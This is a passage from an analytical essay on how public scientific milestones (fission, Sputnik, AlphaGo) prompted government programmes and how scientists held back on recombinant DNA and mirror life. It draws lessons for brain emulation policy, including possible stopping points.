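But readers could notice that articles had stopped appearing. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* tells how Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across recent foreign journals in 1942 that no longer contained any articles on nuclear research. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one. Flyorov had a particular reason to notice, because he had helped discover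 that uranium sometimes splits by itself. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's quoted on the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books, said that the complete lack of American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

Flyorov was right, but his letter was probably not the main reason that Stalin acted. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, write that Soviet spies reported large British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports changed the Kremlin's view that a bomb was a distant prospect. Direct advice from scientists had less effect. In February 1941, Maslov had urged the defence commissar to organise military work on atomic energy (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*), but no weapons programme began for almost two years. An archive's summary of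 a later letter by Kurchatov partly credits both scientists and intelligence reports for the small programme that Stalin started in late 1942 or early 1943.

How much a gap in the journals reveals depends on how often papers normally appear. If they come out independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none for *t* years is

e^(−*rt*).

If a field produces 24 papers a year, the probability of a three-month gap arising by chance is about 1 in 400. At two papers a year, it is 61 per cent. Complete brain maps are so rare that a long wait for the next one is almost no evidence of secrecy. A sudden halt in routine papers on neuron models would be more suspicious.

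A halt in publishing might also be easy to spot in a field of fewer than 500 people, because a state programme that hired 50 of them would remove more than a tenth of the field. But researchers can stop publishing for innocent reasons, such as losing a grant or joining a company, and an intelligence service worried about a race might ignore those reasons.

### How an announcement started the satellite race

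The International Geophysical Year, an earth science programme involving nearly 70 countries, was planned for July 1957 to December 1958. In October 1954 its international scientific council called for satellite launches. In July 1955 the White House press secretary announced that the United States would launch one (Hagerty, 1955, *Statement by James C. Hagerty*). President Eisenhower's advisers hoped that a harmless scientific satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries, so that spy satellites could follow. On 2 August Leonid Sedov, who chaired a Soviet commission on spaceflight, told reporters in Copenhagen to expect a Soviet satellite in the near future.

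NASA's *Korolev and Freedom of Space* argues that the American announcement started a race without Eisenhower realising it. Sergei Korolev, who was developing the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile, had suggested in 1954 that the missile could also launch a satellite. On 30 August 1955, a month after the announcement, a Soviet government commission approved the idea, although missile specialists worried that it would delay their work. When Khrushchev visited Korolev's design bureau the next year, Korolev showed him a model of the satellite and described the American plans.

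Korolev greatly overestimated his American rivals. He received a false report that an American missile test in September 1956 had been a failed satellite launch. Partly because of this, he replaced his planned satellite of about a ton and a half with a much simpler one of about 100 kilograms. He later brought the launch forward by two days, to 4 October 1957, because he feared the Americans would launch during a conference in Washington.

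The Americans were in much less of a hurry. They had passed over an army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier and chosen Vanguard, which carried good instruments but needed a largely new rocket. By the spring of 1957 Vanguard's cost had risen from $20 million to $110 million, and Eisenhower complained that the scientists had "gold-plated" their instruments. After Sputnik, he insisted that his government had never treated the satellite as a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model every team knows it is competing, but here only the Soviets were really trying to win.

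### Why Sputnik still surprised people

The American government had plenty of warning. NASA's history of Vanguard records that Radio Moscow spoke of a coming satellite as early as January 1955. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, report that the CIA estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do it that year. That summer a Soviet scientist told the Soviet press that the launch would happen within months.

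Ryan and Keeley published their account in the CIA's own journal, and the agency had often been accused of missing Sputnik. But minutes of a National Security Council meeting held six days after the launch support their account (National Security Council, 1957). Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told the meeting that the launch had not come as a surprise.

The CIA had strategic warning, meaning it knew roughly what the Soviets could do and when, but not tactical warning, which would have included a date. A review after the launch found that the March estimate had relied more on educated guesses than on facts. According to NASA's account of that night, the satellite crossed the United States twice, unnoticed, before Moscow announced it.

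Sputnik surprised the American public partly because only the administration and a few senior members of Congress had heard the CIA's forecasts. An Ohio congressman who probably had not heard them accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch". Many Americans also disbelieved the Soviet Union's public announcements, including its claim in August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental missile. A satellite overhead was much harder to dismiss, and a rocket similar to the one that put it in orbit could probably carry a nuclear warhead to an American city.

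Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told the council that the launch showed Soviet long-range rockets were even more advanced than the government had thought. Eisenhower had reasons not to worry, including photographs from secret U-2 spy flights which suggested that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. He did not want to reveal these reasons, so he could only ask people to trust him.

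The planned mouse map could surprise people in the same way. Its funders have announced timetables, but few politicians read about connectomics, and the timetables don't show how well a model built on the map will work.

### From "stick to the plan" to NASA

Eisenhower told the October meeting that the government had a good plan and would stick to it. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned against letting the Russians draw the whole scientific community into a race. Another official suggested aiming to be first with the next breakthrough, such as a manned satellite or a flight to the moon, though he said he was not sure he believed this himself.

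The policy lasted about three and a half months. On 22 January 1958, Eisenhower gave the highest priority to certain missile and space programmes, according to the U.S. State Department's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting*. Gleason's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* lists among these programmes Vanguard and other satellites that the defence secretary considered important for political, scientific, psychological or military reasons. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency in February. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July and the National Defense Education Act, which paid for science, mathematics and language teaching, on 2 September.

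Sputnik was one of several causes. The Soviet Union launched a second, much heavier satellite with a dog on board in November, and the first American attempt exploded on the launch pad in December. But the American government had known about Soviet plans since 1955 and had not hurried. It sped up only after the public and Congress had seen the result. A policy statement in *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of documents from NASA's history, lists four reasons for a space programme, including defence and national prestige.

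### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. On 20 July China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan with targets up to 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) is the standard English version.

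Journalists quickly connected these events. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that the defeats had given China a "Sputnik moment", and that Beijing had blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's match. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* and an article on the website of the think tank CNAS (2017) made much the same connection. But all three relied on the *New York Times*, so they count as one piece of evidence. According to the last two, the newspaper's sources were two unidentified professors who had advised the Chinese government. Lee, in *AI Superpowers*, points out that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. The timing is suggestive but does not show that the defeat caused the plan.

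According to the official chronology, the plan originated before Ke Jie's defeat. At a briefing by the State Council Information Office (2017), a deputy science minister said that a group of senior scientists had proposed a national AI programme in July 2016. The leadership quickly accepted the proposal and ordered the plan. Several hundred experts then worked on it, so most of the content probably existed before Ke Jie played. According to Quartz, Ke Jie had written before the match that the future belonged to AI.

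The proposal came four months after the match against Lee Sedol, so the match could have prompted it. But the government was already interested in AI. An "Internet Plus" action plan for AI, with targets for 2018, implemented a guideline that the State Council had issued in 2015, before either match. The deputy minister also said that the Chinese Academy of Engineering had done extensive earlier research. If that research began before March 2016, the case for AlphaGo as the origin is even weaker.

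There were business reasons as well. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), an article in the Academy's journal, noted that large technology companies had bought about 140 AI start-ups since 2011. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) says Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets.

In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) offer another explanation, that a science ministry with declining influence used AI to stay relevant. They describe the plan as a long wish list, with aims from health care to defence, and contrast it with the single clear goal of a moon landing. A government simply reacting to a lost game of Go would probably have produced a narrower plan.

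The official account is biased too, since a minister would rather credit the leadership's foresight than a foreign program's victory. Most likely, officials were already moving towards a national AI policy and the matches made it easier to get money and attention for it, which would make AlphaGo at most a partial trigger.

### How quickly governments reacted

| Public event | State decision | Delay |
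|---|---|---|
| French neutron count, April 1939 | German ministry meeting, April 1939 | 1 week |
| French neutron count, April 1939 | American uranium committee, October 1939 | 6 months |
| French neutron count, April 1939 | Soviet weapons programme, late 1942 or early 1943 | At least 3½ years |
| American satellite announcement, July 1955 | Soviet approval of a satellite launcher, August 1955 | 1 month |
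| Sputnik, October 1957 | Top priority for American missile and space programmes, January 1958 | 3½ months |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | Law creating NASA, July 1958 | 10 months |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | China's AI plan, July 2017 | 16 months |

The United States created NASA within a year of Sputnik, and China's plan came within months of an AlphaGo match only if one counts from the second match. These dates don't support the claim on Neuron Makers, a website that compares the two cases, that the American response took years and the Chinese response took months.

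Apart from the Soviet weapons programme, every decision in the table came within a year and a half of the event. The female fly map has been public for two years. If it were going to set off a programme as directly as Sputnik did, signs of one would probably have appeared by now. But outsiders did not know about the Soviet decision of August 1955 at the time, and much of what historians know about it emerged only after 1991.

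### Three conditions for a trigger

These events had some or all of three features that might lead a government to act: a demonstration ordinary people could grasp, a named rival, and a path to military or economic use that looked short.

| Event | Could laymen grasp it? | Was there a named rival? | Did the path to use look short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Partly, through newspaper warnings | Yes, Germany for the British and Americans | No for a bomb, though closer for power |
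| American satellite announcement, 1955 | It was only a plan | Yes, the United States | Yes, the missile was well advanced |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Yes | Yes, the Soviet Union | Yes, through missiles |
| AlphaGo, 2016–17 | Yes | Yes, an American company | Yes, firms were already using AI |
| Fly maps, 2024 and 2026 | Partly, through video games | No | No |
| Mouse cortex map, 2025 | Hardly | No | No for emulation |

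All four of the older cases involved a rival. The Soviet decision of 1955 suggests that a rival and a short path to the goal can be enough without a demonstration, since Korolev needed only a press statement from Washington and a missile that was nearly ready. A demonstration that laymen understood made the most difference in the United States in 1957, where officials already had the facts and had decided not to race. In 1939 scientists took the news to governments themselves, and public understanding hardly mattered.

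Governments seem to spend less when a usable technology looks far off. In 1939 and early 1940 the United States had an obvious rival and alarming headlines, but most physicists thought a bomb was many years away, and the Briggs committee did almost nothing. People remember these four events because programmes followed, so they cannot show how often similar events fail to lead to a programme.

Connectome milestones have so far met only the first condition, and only in part. Anyone can watch a virtual fly play Doom, but a casual viewer cannot tell how much of its behaviour comes from the connectome. There is no clear rival whose success officials in Beijing or Washington could call a defeat, because the large connectomes came from teams that spanned several institutions and often several countries, and these teams shared their data with everyone.

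A useful human emulation also looks distant, since even Schons's optimistic dates put it 17 years or more after a mouse map. Brain-inspired AI may take less time, and Creemers and colleagues list it among the approaches that China's 2017 plan favoured.

Even without a new brain map, if one government announced a funded programme to emulate a human brain, others might start their own, as the Soviet Union did in 1955 after the United States announced plans for a satellite. But Korolev could promise a launch within two years because his missile was already well advanced. No laboratory could make a comparable promise about a human emulation until its neuron models worked.

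## Public warnings that led scientists to hold back: recombinant DNA and mirror life

In 1939 Leo Szilard failed to keep physicists quiet about fission, because a team in Paris insisted on publishing. Biologists had more success in 1974, when a committee asked colleagues in every country to put off two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment and the leading laboratories agreed. In December 2024 another group of biologists warned against creating mirror life, a type of organism that nobody yet knew how to make, and work towards it seems to have stopped.

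### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1973 biologists showed they could put such a molecule into a bacterium, which copied it each time it divided. Some who heard about this at a conference in June feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from the laboratory and infect people. In a letter that *Science* printed in September, the chairs of the conference, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger.

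The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off a similar experiment after colleagues objected. In a second letter, published in July 1974, his committee asked scientists everywhere not to give bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and not to join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until biologists had assessed the hazards. The journalist Eugene Russo later called the response "remarkably swift", since the technique was only about a year old.

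The committee also wanted an international meeting. It took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. About 140 people came, most of them biologists. One of the five organisers was Sydney Brenner, whose group in Cambridge was then mapping the nematode.

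Almost everyone at Asilomar accepted that each experiment needed both physical containment, such as sealed cabinets, and biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Most work could resume on those terms, but the participants ruled out a few experiments, such as those with the most dangerous disease organisms. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, describes their guidelines as the model for the NIH guidelines, which first appeared in 1976 and which laboratories had to follow if they wanted NIH money.

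Several things made the pause easy to keep. Berg's committee had named particular experiments, so biologists could tell from the letter whether their planned work was included. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and many of them depended on the same funders. Scientists who waited might lose credit for a discovery, but no company would lose sales, because nobody was making money from the technique yet. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) reports that the methods had no practical applications yet, though the organisers expected important ones.

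The wait was also short. Seven months after the letter, most of the scientists who had stopped work learned how they could resume it. A pause on human emulation might have to last for decades, and Asilomar is weak evidence about whether scientists would keep one that long.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union was a party to it, but in 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories that worked on biological weapons, and they expanded it after the treaty took effect. Its scientists used the new genetics to try to make plague and other bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which was close to the first kind of experiment that Berg's committee had asked everyone to avoid.

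Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed.

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, so the Soviet programme broke no promise that scientists made there. But the programme shows that a voluntary agreement can work well among scientists who publish their results while a government carries out similar experiments in secret. Biologists could hold one another to the guidelines through grants, journals and reputation, which mattered little in a closed military laboratory. The governments' own treaty did not stop the secret work either, because it had no inspections.

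If emulation researchers agreed to stop, a secret state programme might carry on with less competition but fewer published results to copy. The net effect would depend on how much of the work the state could do alone. The field is small, so the state would have few experienced people to recruit.

### What a mirror organism would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would have every such molecule reversed. Existing life cannot evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

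Scientists might build a mirror bacterium by combining two lines of research. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and mirror DNA thousands of units long. Other laboratories are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from non-living parts. If those laboratories succeed, and chemists can supply mirror versions of all the parts, somebody could use the same method to make one.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued in *Science* that nobody should. Some of the 38 authors had themselves hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had begun by doubting that the danger was serious. They changed their minds for the following reasons:

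- Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that immune cells need to do before they can respond, and did not reliably lead to antibodies.
- Bacteria constantly leak through the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them away. Mirror bacteria might survive and multiply, in people and in many other species.
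- The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them.
- Mirror bacteria would not necessarily starve. *E. coli*, for example, can live on nutrients that have no left or right form.

The group did not trust containment to solve the problem. A laboratory could make its mirror bacteria dependent on an artificial nutrient, but once they existed, someone else could fairly easily remove that dependence through engineering. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could spread them through whole ecosystems.

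Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. Two of them later estimated 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health. James Smith, another co-author, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion.

They recommended that funders refuse to support any attempt to make a mirror organism. They also wanted to stop two earlier steps, making a complete mirror genome and making a full set of mirror proteins. Anyone determined to build the organism would then face several obstacles that are slow and expensive to overcome. They did not ask for new limits on individual mirror molecules, which are useful in medicine.

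The 1973 letter on recombinant DNA followed a dramatic experiment. The scientists who warned about mirror life instead looked at two technologies that were advancing separately and worked out what would happen if somebody combined them. Emulation researchers could do the same for scanning, modelling and compute without waiting for a mouse emulation.

### What scientists and governments had done by October 2026

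According to the Think Global Health article, work to make mirror bacteria has stopped, and nearly 100 people signed a statement against it after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, also found no sign of an active project, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded work on mirror life, some as recently as 2019.

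Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025, and The Debrief reports a consensus among them that scientists' own restraint would not be enough.

Official bodies began by giving advice. The UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025) contains notes from a meeting of experts that January and is not a statement of policy. The experts wanted regulators to distinguish clearly between mirror components and anything that can reproduce itself. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO agreed that there was still time to prevent the risk. A month later, in *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone could make such an organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and supported a worldwide moratorium.

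The US Government then banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. A footnote in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds the creation of mirror organisms to the definition. The policy is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Scientists who find that their work falls into this category must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose access to federal life science funding for up to five years.

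The policy has large gaps. A laboratory with only private money can ignore it, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such research in the country would require a new law. The policy also exempts most research done entirely on computers. A brain emulation rule designed the same way would cover microscopes and tissue but not the neuron models, which mostly determine how much warning there would be.

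No treaty bans mirror life. In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urge the United States to seek joint restraint with China before scientific progress or rivalry makes an agreement impossible. They want monitoring and verification, which the biological weapons treaty lacked. They also advise the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. Such a promise would be much harder for a government to accept for emulation, because it might believe that the other country would gain a decisive lead.

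Kalra and colleagues see few reliable early signs of mirror life. They think waiting for a clearer signal would be a mistake, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. The case resembles Bostrom's abrupt scenario for emulation, and it shows that scientists can sometimes agree to hold back without a series of increasingly alarming results.

### Doubts about the mirror life warning

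Nobody has ever observed a mirror bacterium, so the case against it rests on inference. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by authors from the National University of Singapore, calls many of the risks extrapolations and "not settled science". They support the warning, but point out that nobody can confirm some of the worst outcomes without making the organism. A mirror bacterium would also start with fewer usable nutrients. According to kz24.news, a Russian-language news site, British advisers said the reversed molecules that hide the bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells.

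Other critics object to the priority the warning received. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, reports that several scientists and doctors called the warning a dangerous distraction from virus experiments that could start a pandemic now. They might be right about priorities even if mirror bacteria are as dangerous as Adamala and colleagues fear.

These doubts would matter more if mirror bacteria were more useful. Their main proposed use is to manufacture mirror molecules, and WHO notes that chemists may be able to make enough of these without the bacteria. Someone who thought a catastrophe very unlikely could still decide that making the bacteria was not worth the risk.

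Doubts matter more for the earlier steps, which have benefits of their own. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid, including a drug for dialysis patients made almost entirely of such amino acids. Scientists agreed to avoid the final step, but they still dispute how far back to draw the line. Some would draw it at mirror ribosomes, which would let a mirror cell make its own proteins, while Adamala and colleagues had drawn it at a full genome and a full set of proteins.

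Still, early action was possible because the final step was clear, very few groups could afford it, and almost nobody would lose anything soon by giving it up. The proposal for a threshold also came before any company or ministry had invested enough to have a reason to oppose it.

### Which of these conditions emulation meets

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people work in the field, so a meeting the size of Asilomar could hold more than a quarter of them. But far more people could join, as the fly video games showed, because a modeller needs just a published map and a computer. Only scanning is confined to a few well-equipped centres.

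Waiting would do more harm than it did in the other two cases, because a pause on all brain mapping would delay research into brain disorders to avoid a danger that may be decades away. Biologists faced a similar problem with mirror molecules and exempted them from their warning. Emulation researchers could likewise exempt ordinary maps, but they would have to decide how large or detailed a map must be to count as a step towards a human emulation.

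Brain emulation researchers have not agreed on where the danger begins. Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder ranks animals by roughly how difficult their brains would be to emulate, but it does not mark a danger point. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* comes closer to a usable threshold by defining a minimal brain emulation. The model must include nearly all of the neurons and an accurate map of their synapses, represent different types of cell, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. The report defines a whole brain as at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume. But these standards are for judging whether an emulation is complete, and a model of 90 per cent of a human brain might be just as valuable to a government.

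Researchers also disagree about what to fear from emulation. The scientists who warned about mirror life came to agree, including those who had wanted to build the organism. But Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably be safer if it arrived earlier, while the 2026 post on partial brain emulations argues that the research does harm on balance. A mirror bacterium would also threaten the country that made it, whereas a government might expect to gain from a human emulation, so some governments might still want to go ahead even if every researcher agreed on the danger.

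It is unclear whether anyone has proposed a commitment that would take effect at a particular emulation milestone. In the best-known proposals, Shulman favoured treaties backed by inspection, and Eckersley and Sandberg favoured open research. Neither proposal depends on a laboratory reaching a particular milestone.

The table gives four possible stopping points, to illustrate what such a commitment would have to settle.

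| Possible stopping point | Could outsiders tell? | Cost of stopping there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning more than 1 per cent of one human brain in enough detail to trace its neurons | Probably, from the number of microscopes | Delays work on how distant parts of the human brain connect | Does nothing to limit neuron models |
| Emulating a whole mouse brain | Only if the laboratory publishes | Delays a possible tool for studying brain disorders | Experts may dispute whether a model has passed |
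| Inferring how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry | Hardly | Holds up ordinary neuroscience | Small groups could do it in private |
| Running a model of a whole human brain | Perhaps, from the size of the computer | Little, until the model works | Leaves no lead time |

The first comes closest to the steps that Adamala and colleagues wanted to block. A laboratory can measure it, and nobody is near it. The largest human sample mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, while 1 per cent of a human brain is 10,000 to 15,000 cubic millimetres, more than 20 mouse brains' worth of tissue. Medical researchers would therefore have plenty of room to work. The limit would have to apply to each brain rather than each laboratory, because otherwise a hundred laboratories could together scan a whole brain.

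If modelling matures late, the limit would also preserve the delay from having to scan a human brain. Researchers could agree to keep the limit until a mouse emulation has passed its tests and governments have had time to respond, though they would first have to agree on the tests.
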